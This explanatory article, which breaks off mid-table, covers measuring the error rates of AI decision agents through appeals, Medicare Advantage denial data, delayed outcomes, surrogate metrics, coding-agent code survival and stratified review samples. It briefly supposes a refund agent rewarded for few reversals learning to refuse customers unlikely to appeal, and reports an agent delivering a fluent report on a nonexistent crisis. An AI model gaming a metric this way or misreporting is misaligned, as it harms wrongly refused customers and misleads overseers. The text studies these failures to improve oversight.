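| Share of wrongful refusals that end in a reversal (p) | Wrongful refusals | Error rate among refusals |
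|---|---|---|
| 100% | 980 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 1,960 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 4,900 | 24.5% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 49% |

The retailer would see the same 2,000 appeals and 1,400 reversals in every row. If it assumes that staff decided every appeal correctly but assumes nothing about the 18,000 unappealed cases, all of those could be wrong, and the error rate could be as high as 97 percent.

The last row of the table is the result of a common mistake. Staff found errors in 980 of the 2,000 appealed refusals, and the row extends that 49 percent to all 20,000 refusals. This assumes, without basis, that wrongly refused customers are no more likely to appeal than rightly refused ones. Customers who know they are in the right probably appeal more often, which would make 49 percent too high. But some of the customers with the best claims may be the least able to pursue them, and there is no way to tell from the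 appeals data how many there are.

Changes in the number of reversals over time are just as hard to interpret. If the retailer adds an "appeal" button to its refusal messages, reversals will probably rise even though the agent is no worse. If an operator rewards the agent for having few reversals, the agent might learn to refuse customers who seldom appeal, and reversals would then fall while errors stayed the same or rose.

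The information needed to do this deliberately may not be hard to get. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that a working group at the insurer UnitedHealthcare met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

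Some of the most detailed recent figures on contested decisions come from Medicare Advantage. These private insurance plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers together denied 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group,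 processed half of all the requests and denied 14 percent of them, while insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they processed themselves. The insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's denials that were appealed.

At these rates, 10,000 requests lead to 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Reversals make up 95 percent of appeals but only 17 percent of denials, because nobody appealed 984 of the denials. HHS OIG concludes from these figures that insurers at first denied some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. It does not estimate how many of those were wrong.

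Figures from KFF, a US health policy research organisation, allow a comparison. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) covers two higher-cost kinds of care, using data from a companion HHS OIG study, and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all services. The last column is the share of denials that patients appealed multiplied by the overturn rate.

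| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Reversal rate among denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The overturn rate for denials of nursing-facility care is more than twice the rate for denials of long-term hospital care, but the reversal rates are much closer, at 17 and 13 percent. Neither comparison shows which kind of denial is more often wrong, because patients appealed twice as large a share of the long-term hospital denials and nobody knows how the unappealed cases would have turned out.

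KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard, non-urgent requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that patients appealed. The 12 percent is not directly comparable with the previous year's 7.7 percent, because it leaves out smaller insurers and weights the rest by their number of members. That weighting gives more influence to companies like UnitedHealth Group that receive few requests per member and deny a large share of them.

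No reversal rate can be calculated for 2025 either, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reported overturning 0 percent of appeals did not have to say whether it had received any.

Overturn rates also depend on what happens after an appeal fails. In the same data, the rate was 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in private plans for Medicaid (the US programme for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but this does not happen in the other two markets. KFF reports that HHS OIG suggested the prospect of independent review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at first appeals.

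KFF's July analysis suggests an explanation less favorable to insurers. An insurer that expects few appeals may concede them rather than risk losing before the independent reviewer, because a loss there counts against the plan's public star rating. Under either explanation, the overturn rate would rise without any change in the original denials.

In the extreme case, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of appealed nursing-facility denials, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The original denials may have been very poor, or the company may reverse almost any denial that a patient appeals. If the company does reverse almost any appealed denial, a correct denial is as likely to be reversed as a wrong one, so the result of an appeal is almost no help in identifying which denials were errors.

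### What part AI played

These figures are not error rates for AI. HHS OIG's summary of the nursing-facility study does not mention AI. The Senate letter says the three largest insurers insisted that human reviewers had to make every final denial. It also says the subcommittee had documented ways employees may have felt pressure to follow a machine's recommendation.

The subcommittee's 2024 report cites a January 2022 presentation that described a naviHealth employee using an algorithm called nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare had also approved a system for "machine assisted" authorisation, in which a doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. But the subcommittee's staff did not establish how far the denials came from predictive technology and how far from human discretion. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman, reporters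 for the health news outlet STAT, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations".

AI may therefore have influenced some of these denials, but nobody has shown how many. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association that represents care providers, treats naviHealth's 97 percent overturn rate as how often an algorithm or AI tool "get[s] the decision wrong". This confuses an overturn rate with an error rate, and people may have made the decisions it attributes to software.

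The figures are still useful to anyone who runs an AI agent. People's reasons for appealing a refusal, or accepting it, are much the same whether a person or a program made the decision. An operator that publishes only an overturn rate also leaves the same questions unanswered.

### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the HHS OIG reports lacked context. According to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, in the trade publication Becker's, AHIP argued that insurers deny some requests for administrative reasons, such as a missing document or an out-of-network provider. It added that insurers often overturn a denial because the provider's office has supplied information left out of the first request.

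The same point applies to the retailer's 420 refusals, and KFF also gives missing documents as a possible cause of high overturn rates. If AHIP is right, some of the 205 reversals per 10,000 requests were not errors, and even the 17 percent reversal rate is too high to serve as a lower bound on errors. But the argument gives no reason to think that the 984 unappealed denials were correct. Insurers may also be wrong that a document was missing, since a 2022 HHS OIG audit found that some requests refused on that ground already had enough in the file.

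Insurers do not have to report why they reversed each denial, so the public figures cannot show what share of reversals AHIP's explanation accounts for.

### Who contests a decision, and who does not

An appeal takes time, some knowledge of the procedure and a belief that it might succeed. *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* comes from the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group that runs a telephone helpline and often hears from people who do not know how to begin an appeal or cannot wait for care while one is decided.

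The share of people who appeal also varies widely between organisations. According to KFF's January analysis, patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials by the insurer Kaiser and 19.9 percent of denials by CVS in 2024. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may explain part of the gap. Even if the two insurers made the same proportion of errors, CVS could easily have several times as many reversals per denial.

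The retailer should therefore calculate the share of refusals that customers appeal in each group it can identify, for example by language, order value or contact channel. If customers who write in a second language have few refusals overturned, the agent may be treating them well, or they may have trouble appealing. The retailer can tell which only by reading refusals that those customers did not appeal.

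Wrongful grants are even harder to find this way, because a customer who receives a refund the policy does not allow has no reason to report it. For the agent's 80,000 grants, p is therefore close to zero, and there will be almost no reversals whatever the error rate. An agent that granted all 100,000 claims would have no appeals.

Wrongful approvals are usually found only if the organisation that pays for them looks for them. The Senate subcommittee's 2024 report describes how CVS did this while testing a model for approving hospital and nursing admissions. A version built to approve as many requests as possible approved too many that CVS thought it should deny, and CVS recorded these as "Mistake" approvals. They may not have been mistakes under Medicare's rules, since CVS had a financial interest in how they were classified. Patients contest refusals and payers look for wrongful approvals,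 so neither group's findings represent all the decisions.

### Outcomes that a refusal prevents

If an agent lets a fraudulent card payment through, the cardholder may notice it and ask for a chargeback. If the agent blocks a payment, no money moves, so there can be no chargeback to show whether the payment was fraudulent. The operator can therefore count the frauds the agent missed, but can count the honest payments it blocked only if the senders complain.

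This is another case of selective labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give two more examples in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A court learns whether a defendant commits an offence before trial only if it grants bail, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. In the paper, the recorded outcome is Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if Y\* is observable and 0 if not. An accuracy figure based only on cases with Z = 1 can be too high where accuracy matters most, for example if defendants who were refused bail would not have committed an offence before trial.

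Liu and colleagues study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but their two ways of handling missing outcomes also apply here. One is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes and work out every result consistent with the observed data. The retailer's range of 4.9 to 94.9 percent is a simple example of this, and it is too wide to act on.

The other approach is to assume that, among cases with the same recorded attributes, those with a known outcome are no different from those without one. An analyst can then weight the observed cases as they would a review sample and get a single estimate. The assumption is hard to believe for appeals. Of two customers with identical records, one may know the parcel is sitting in the hallway, and that customer is less likely to appeal.

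The method also requires every kind of case to have some chance of an observed outcome. If an agent blocks every payment from one country, there are no completed payments from that country to give extra weight to, and more data on other payments won't make up for that.

### Failures that nobody notices

An agent can also fail without giving anyone a reason to object. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant agent in live use. The agent ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising news and research, and sent the results to its owner through chat apps. Wu documented 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in which something went wrong while every automated indicator showed no problem. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks at the time of writing.

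These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People caught about 70 percent of them by reading the agent's output and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow or a missing analysis from the previous day. In one incident, error messages from a failed job got into the text that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a fluent analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine report.

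Wu also found that the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could not have fully caught it. For 13 of the 15, the checks added afterwards would have stopped at least half of the failures of the same kind.

Wu acknowledges most of the study's limits. It covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves. Wu also selected incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the 70 percent does not show that people are better at finding errors in general. The study leaves out failures that were still unnoticed in June, which may include those that went undetected the longest. The retailer is also less able to notice errors than Wu, who knew what the reports should contain. A customer who requests a refund sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the agent has wrongly paid many other customers.

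In the 13-hour failure, the agent wrote notes into a file that the system used for a special purpose. Every reply to the user then became an automatic acknowledgement, which the system deleted before delivery. The retailer's customers need a way to appeal without messaging the refund agent, because a similar fault could block their appeals too.

In the 60-day failure, the tools for diagnosing a broken backup lacked permission to look at it and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A week without complaints could likewise mean that the complaint form is broken. The retailer can find out by submitting a few test complaints and checking whether they arrive.

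### Recording why each decision was reversed

The figure of 980 errors depended on knowing that 420 reversals followed new documents. To obtain such figures, staff have to record a reason for each reversal when they make it, from a short list that separates errors from everything else:

| Reason for reversal | Was the original decision wrong? |
|---|---|
| Staff applied the policy correctly to the same facts, and the agent had not | Yes |
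| New evidence proved a fact that was already true and already made the refund due | Yes, even if the agent could not have known |
| The customer supplied a document that the policy requires | No |
| Staff made a goodwill payment or wanted to avoid a dispute | No |
| The policy changed after the decision | No, under the version then in force |
| The file does not show the reason | Unknown, and counted separately |

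The second and third reasons both involve new documents, so a single code for "new information" would mix errors with correct decisions. Suppose a customer appeals with a letter from the carrier confirming that it had lost the parcel before the agent refused the claim. The refusal was wrong because the policy already allowed the refund. But if the policy requires a photograph before payment and the customer sends it only on appeal, the original refusal was correct.

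The people who choose the code may prefer one that protects their department, such as "Customer sent a new document" instead of "our agent misread the policy". Someone outside the department should compare a sample of the codes with the file as it stood when the agent decided, to check, for example, whether the document was missing.

### Auditing decisions that nobody contested

Reason codes improve the count of known errors but provide no information about the 18,000 refusals that were not appealed. The retailer has to have people review random samples of both those refusals and the 80,000 grants. Even a modest random sample can considerably narrow the range of 4.9 to 94.9 percent, whereas reading more appealed cases would not narrow it.

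TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that HHS OIG could not determine from the denial and appeal rates whether the denials were appropriate, and that it plans to examine a sample of case files in depth.

A reviewer may not be able to settle a case from the file. For example, the record of a blocked payment doesn't show whether the cardholder would have disputed it. In such cases, the operator may need to create the missing outcome.

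### Letting a few blocked payments through

Suppose a bank's agent decides to block 10,000 card payments of under $50 each in a month. The bank could let 100 of them through, chosen at random, and wait long enough for most chargebacks to arrive. If 30 turned out to be fraudulent, the bank would estimate that about 30 percent of the agent's blocks on small payments stop fraud and about 70 percent stop honest customers. With only 100 payments, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points. The bank could lose at most $5,000 on the payments themselves.

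The bank has to choose which blocked payments to release at random, because if employees pick the ones that look safe, the released group will contain less fraud than the blocked one. Its decision records must also include each payment's chance of release, and store the release itself separately as an override. The estimate covers only payments under $50, since larger ones had no chance of release. It is also affected by errors in chargebacks, because some cardholders overlook a fraud and others dispute a payment they made.

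Random release is acceptable only where a mistake would do little harm and the operator can repair it. The operator should also randomize in the direction that harms people less. An insurer might approve a few treatments that it would otherwise have denied, but it should not deny treatments at random to find out who is harmed.

Letting through a random sample of refused cases is useful only when the outcome shows whether the refusal was correct. A released payment either draws a chargeback or does not, but a refund paid at random reveals little, because honest and dishonest customers will both take the money and say nothing. A retailer will learn more about its refused refunds by asking the carrier what happened to a random sample of the parcels.

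## Allowing for the delay before outcomes arrive

The 1,400 reversals in the refund example are a final count. Customers take time to appeal and staff take time to decide, so after four weeks only 700 had been made. A manager who compared those 700 with an older month's final 1,400 would conclude that errors had halved, even though the agent was no better than before.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". In card fraud, for example, a bank can treat most payments as honest or fraudulent only after customers have had time to react (Pozzolo et al., 2015). For insurance claims, the wait can last years.

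### Estimating the maturity curve

The retailer can correct for the delay using its own past data. It groups refusals by the month in which the agent made them, then counts each group's reversals by age, which means the time since the refusal. Suppose customers have eight weeks to appeal and staff have four more to decide, so that no reversal arrives after week 12. Each month has 20,000 refusals, and the example month is June. At the end of July, the cumulative counts are:

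| Month of refusal | By 2 weeks | By 4 weeks | By 8 weeks | By 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 280 | 710 | 1,200 | 1,420 |
| March | 280 | 700 | 1,190 | 1,400 |
| April | 280 | 690 | 1,180 | 1,380 |
| May | 280 | 700 | 1,190 | Not yet known |
| June | 280 | 700 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Even when a refusal from 1 June is eight weeks old, the four-week column counts only reversals from its first four weeks. Every refusal in a column has therefore had the same amount of time to be reversed.

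The maturity curve F(t) gives the share of eventual reversals that have arrived by age t. The retailer estimates it from the three complete months:

```
F(t) = reversals by age t ÷ final reversals

F(4 weeks) = (710 + 700 + 690) ÷ (1,420 + 1,400 + 1,380)
           = 2,100 ÷ 4,200 = 50%

projected final count = count so far ÷ F(t)
June: 700 ÷ 0.50 = 1,400
```

The same calculation gives 20 percent at two weeks and 85 percent at eight. The projection counts expected reversals, some of which will not be errors.

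Dividing by a small maturity percentage magnifies errors. Chance alone can easily move a count of 700 by about 50 in either direction, which moves the projection by about 100. At two weeks, chance can move the projection by about 165, and an error in the curve also matters more. If the true maturity at that age were 25 percent instead of 20, June's 280 early reversals would imply a final total of 1,120 instead of 1,400.

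The retailer can test the method on completed months by projecting each month's total from its four-week count, using a curve built only from earlier months. It also needs a separate curve for each kind of signal, because a chargeback through a bank may take much longer than an appeal to the retailer's own staff.

### Using groups that are still under observation

The curve above leaves out May and June, although both contain useful data. Survival analysis can include these incomplete groups. It treats a case as censored if observation ends before the event happens. For example, a June refusal that still stands is censored because the analyst knows only that it lasted at least four weeks.

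Kaplan and Meier published the standard method in 1958. For each interval, the analyst takes the refusals that are still standing and still under observation, and works out what share of them staff reversed during the interval:

| Weeks since refusal | Months observed | Refusals standing at the start | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | February to June | 100,000 | 3,500 | 3.50% |
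| 4 to 8 | February to May | 77,200 | 1,960 | 2.54% |
| 8 to 12 | February to April | 56,430 | 630 | 1.12% |

To estimate the chance that a refusal still stands after 12 weeks, the analyst multiplies the chances of it not being reversed in each interval. The result is 0.9650 × 0.9746 × 0.9888 = 0.93, so the estimated reversal rate is 7 percent. June's refusals count only in the first row, which lets the analyst use the data available for them without assuming that they will never be reversed.

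This works only if June's refusals turn out the way those from the older months did. The end of the curve is also based on the fewest cases. *A Milestone-Based Framework for Characterizing Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Immunotherapy Trials* (2026) describes a trial in which the curve for patients on the drug sunitinib fell to zero when only a few remained under observation. It cites a rule of thumb that the end of the curve is more reliable while 10 to 20 percent of patients remain.

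Another event can make a reversal impossible. Suppose a customer wins a chargeback after a refusal and so never appeals. If the analyst treated that refusal as censored, they would be assuming that staff might still have reversed it later, and the estimated reversal rate would be too high. The analyst should keep the refusal in the denominator as one that will never be reversed.

### What breaks the projection

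Suppose the retailer hires more appeals staff, and 80 percent of reversals now arrive within four weeks. For a month with the usual 1,400 reversals, 1,120 would have arrived by then. Dividing by the old 50 percent would give an estimated total of 2,240, so faster appeals would make errors appear to have risen by 60 percent.

A changed deadline is a bigger problem. If customers have four weeks to appeal instead of eight, some will appeal sooner and others will miss the deadline. The final number of appeals will fall even if the agent makes just as many errors, and a new maturity curve can't account for the missing appeals.

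New kinds of cases also change the curve. If the retailer starts selling furniture and staff have to inspect damaged items in person, reversals of furniture refusals may take ten weeks. A month with many of these refusals would look misleadingly good at four weeks. The retailer should give furniture its own curve, but it can't estimate one from a complete group until the first furniture refusals are 12 weeks old.

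Such changes are easier to spot if the retailer records the date of each appeal separately from the date of the staff's decision. When staff work faster, the time from appeal to decision shortens, but the time from refusal to appeal doesn't change. The retailer can then combine its old data on when customers appeal with recent data on how quickly staff decide.

### Choosing how long to wait

One alternative to projecting is to count only decisions whose whole follow-up window has passed. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes a system for predicting online purchases that assigns the label "no purchase" only after the full window is over. Waiting leaves the operator with old data, but shortening the window to reduce the delay misclassifies late purchasers as people who never bought.

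Early in a trial, little of the data may be complete. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives the example of a retailer that enrols customers in an email campaign over four weeks and allows each customer two weeks to buy something. After 2.8 weeks, the two-week window has closed for only two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far. Those customers enrolled first and may differ from later ones, for instance if the campaign began during a sale.

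The right follow-up window depends on how fast the signals arrive. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) analysed about 16 million ad clicks, with purchases up to 30 days later. Twelve hours of follow-up provided a little under half of the information about who would eventually buy, and 30 days provided nearly all of it. Solozobov reports that windows of 120 days or more are common in payments, but that they are based on custom and their error rates are unknown.

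Two windows make sense for the refund agent. The retailer can use a four-week projection to detect a sudden rise in reversals while there is still time to limit the harm, and put the 12-week count in the permanent record. In any comparison, it should use the same window for every group.

### When an early signal can stand in for a late one

Four weeks may still be too long to wait if the retailer has just released a new version of the agent. The retailer might prefer a signal that arrives within a day, such as an angry reply to a refusal. Statisticians call this kind of early substitute a surrogate, and in 1989 Prentice set out a framework for using surrogates in clinical trials.

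An angry reply has to do more than predict reversals among past decisions. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes two assumptions behind the usual method. Under surrogacy, once the analyst knows the early signal, knowing which version of the agent made the decision adds nothing to the prediction of the late outcome. Under comparability, the relationship in the older data also holds in the new data. Chen writes the first condition as:

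```
E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Y = late outcome (reversal)       S = early signal (angry reply)
T = version of the agent          X = facts known about the case
```

Suppose 4,000 of the old version's 20,000 refusals drew an angry reply. Staff reversed 1,000 of those (25 percent) and 400 of the other 16,000 (2.5 percent). The new version makes the same decisions but writes more politely, and only 2,000 customers reply angrily. Applying the old percentages gives a forecast of 500 + 450 = 950 reversals, nearly a third fewer than before. But if customers appeal as before, there will be 1,400. The surrogacy condition fails because the politer wording changed the early signal without changing the decisions.

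The early signal can even move in the opposite direction from the outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a medical treatment may improve a surrogate marker and harm the patient. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook stopped using some measures of content quality to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

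Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom did not consider such reversals a widespread problem. They cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the late outcome itself. For the retailer, reversals in the first two weeks are therefore probably a better guide than angry replies.

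An early signal becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict much about activity on day 60. The refund agent could have the same problem if its developers trained it to avoid angry replies.

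Statistical tests often fail to detect a bad surrogate. Chen used data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers to predict purchases from website visits. The resulting estimate of the campaign's effect was off by 24.9 percent, but a test designed to reveal such problems raised a warning in only 11 percent of the random splits of the data. Monitoring the agent's inputs has a similar weakness. In Solozobov's simulations with about 590,000 card payments, it detected changes in the payments' recorded features but missed changes that affected only which payments were fraudulent.

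The retailer therefore has to follow some cases to the end. After a major change to the agent, it could send a random share of claims to the old version for a month, then compare how often each version's decisions had been reversed at 12 weeks. If the early signal predicted the difference correctly, the retailer has some reason to trust it for similar changes, though not for very different ones.

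### Code written by agents

Open-source projects on GitHub provide a detailed public record of delayed outcomes because they keep a history of later changes. A coding agent proposes a change as a pull request, which the project merges if it accepts it. Somebody may later revert the change, fix a bug in it or rewrite some of its lines.

Researchers have used these events to compare agents with human programmers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted follow-up fixes. Three other studies measured how long the added lines survived: *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) and *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Some of their results are hazard ratios,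 which compare how likely agents' and people's lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer.

| Study | Event | Unit and window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Revert | Pull request, 90 days | Codex 6.1%, people 11.5%, Devin 14.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix | Pull request, 30 days | Agents 3.68%, people 2.34% |
| Popescu and colleagues | Any change to the added lines | Commit (a saved set of changes), 3 days to 3 weeks | People's commits kept all their lines more often than every agent's |
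| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Line, up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.11, not significant |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | Line, with equal weight for each pull request, at least 5 months | Hazard ratio 0.83, so agents' lines lasted longer |

The choice of event alone can reverse a ranking. Two studies drew on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents in Kraishan's study, but the highest rate of verified fixes in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, at 5.5 percent compared with 3.7 percent for the agent Devin. This may be because a project can deal with a bug by repairing the code or by removing it.

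Neither event is easy to identify. Kraishan looked for reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This misses rewrites that nobody labelled as reverts, and it could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9 percent of agents' merged pull requests were followed by a fix that touched a file the agent had edited. Human annotators and a model judge then checked whether each fix repaired the agent's own change, which reduced the figure to 4.5 percent.

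A changed line is even weaker evidence of a fault, since people also change code to add features. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines received bug fixes and other corrective changes at 1.49 times the rate of people's lines, although the overall rates did not differ significantly. This result may depend on how researchers classify the changes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied a similar design to their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 when they identified bug fixes by keywords in commit messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

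Censoring affects these comparisons too. By the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8 percent of agents' lines had survived, compared with 65.6 percent of people's, but agents' lines were newer on average and so had had less time to change. The apparent advantage disappeared in a survival model that accounted for this and compared code within the same repository (a project's store of code).

A short follow-up window can miss differences that appear later. In *Will It Survive?*, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so a two-week study would have found no difference. A longer window excludes recent code, which can also change the result. When Rahman and colleagues required eight months of follow-up in their later study, Devin's hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The requirement excluded 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests because they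 were too recent. This exclusion caused the rise, since following the remaining pull requests for only 150 days gave almost the same ratio, 1.72.

Much of that swing came from one pull request, which contained 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines and had hardly changed. When every line counts equally, that pull request dominates the result and Devin's ratio is 0.90. The ratio is 1.19 when every pull request counts equally and 1.56 when every block of adjacent lines does. *Will It Survive?* illustrates the problem with an invented repository in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91 percent counted by line and 1 percent counted by pull request.

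The comparison group matters because some projects rewrite their code much more often than others. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories, so comparing their revert rates partly means comparing different projects. Rahman and colleagues applied the design of Popescu and colleagues to their own data and compared code only within the same repositories. The differences between agents and people disappeared, except that GitHub Copilot's lines lasted longer than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared code within repositories, but the odds of needing a fix were still 1.62 times as high for agents' code as for people's.

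Lines in the same repository also tend to change together, so a million lines are not a million independent observations. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with people's across repositories. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of the analyses. When they allowed for the grouping of lines by repository, it did so in only 3, no more than after they shuffled the labels at random. They found no difference within repositories, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and people's, so the study could have detected only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13.

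The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot. Their lines of code lasted longer than people's in 42 of 44 estimates, though the difference was often not statistically significant.

A company that wants to judge its own coding agent should choose the event to count, the time window, the unit and the comparison group before it looks at the results. Verified fixes and reverts per merged pull request are a more direct measure of whether the agent's changes were correct than the number of lines that survive. The company can count them 30 and 90 days after each merge, leave out pull requests that haven't yet reached those ages, and compare the agent with people working on similar tasks in the same repository.

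## Drawing a stratified sample for human review

The retailer still has no error rate for its refund agent. The rule checks miss facts outside the record, and the appeals cover only 2,000 refusals. Suppose the retailer can also pay people to read 1,000 of June's 100,000 decisions. That is enough to estimate the error rate usefully if the retailer draws the decisions at random and knows each one's chance of selection.

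### Why suspicious cases alone give no error rate

Spending all 1,000 reviews on the 2,000 decisions that the rule checks flagged would make errors easiest to find, but it would leave the overall error rate very uncertain. Even if reviewers read all 2,000 and found 1,200 errors, they would know nothing about the other 98,000 decisions, as with the refusals that nobody appealed. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 99.2 percent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for partly checked model outputs and distinguishes them from sampling error, which an analyst can calculate from the design of a random sample.

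Reviewing only the decisions the agent was unsure about has the same flaw. Choi and colleagues asked eight models for their confidence in answers to questions about images. All eight were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 percentage points. Reviewing only the low-confidence answers would have missed the errors the models were sure about. Confidence can still be useful for dividing outputs into strata, even when it is badly wrong, because reviewers measure accuracy from a random sample within each stratum.

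A simple random sample avoids this bias, but it contains few of the cases that the retailer most wants to study. Of 1,000 decisions drawn this way, about 20 would be flagged. In Jarmak's example, 2 percent of the items in a stream are clear defects, so a random sample of 100 would include about two. A grader that missed one of them would appear to miss half of all defects. YouTube had this problem when it measured how many videos broke its rules, according to *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019). Uniform samples contained too few violations for an accurate estimate, so YouTube sampled some videos at higher rates and corrected for the unequal rates afterwards.

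### Steps in drawing the sample

The retailer can do the same with five steps:

1. Define the population. The retailer lists every decision that the agent made on a real claim in June, including refusals. A decision missing from the list has no chance of review.
2. Choose strata using facts known about every decision before review. Here these are whether a rule check flagged the decision, whether it was a grant or a refusal, and how much money was at stake.
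3. Set a minimum number of reviews for each stratum, so that none goes unexamined.
4. Draw at random within each stratum, using a program rather than a person's choice.
5. Weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its size in the population.

Each decision must belong to exactly one stratum. The retailer puts all 2,000 flagged decisions in one stratum, whatever their value, and divides the rest into strata of 19,000 refusals, 4,000 high-value grants and 75,000 other grants. Within the flagged stratum, it draws equal numbers of grants and refusals because the stratum contains 1,000 of each.

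The minimum matters most for strata that look safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system is more likely to sample content that many people saw or that a safety model rated as risky. It adds a small constant to every risk score, so even content rated harmless has some chance of selection.

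Once the program has drawn the sample, reviewers must not swap a difficult file for an easier one. If they can't judge a file, they should record that and keep it in the sample. Each reviewed decision among the 75,000 other grants will represent 300, so five unclear files there would leave 1,500 decisions unresolved and add 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall error rate.

US states have checked unemployment benefits in a similar way for decades. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that each state draws random samples every week from its payments and from three kinds of denial. Most states are assigned at least 480 payments a year, and they review 150 denials of each kind. The programme also records how many payments and denials each week's sample was drawn from, so that analysts can weight the results. It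 has data on payments from 1988 but began checking denials only in 2001, so for 13 years it could not measure how often states wrongly refused people.

### Weighting the results

The reviewers find 166 errors in the 1,000 decisions:

| Stratum | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Sampling weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 | 1,200 |
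| Unflagged refusals | 19,000 | 400 | 32 | 8% | 47.5 | 1,520 |
| Unflagged high-value grants | 4,000 | 150 | 9 | 6% | 26.7 | 240 |
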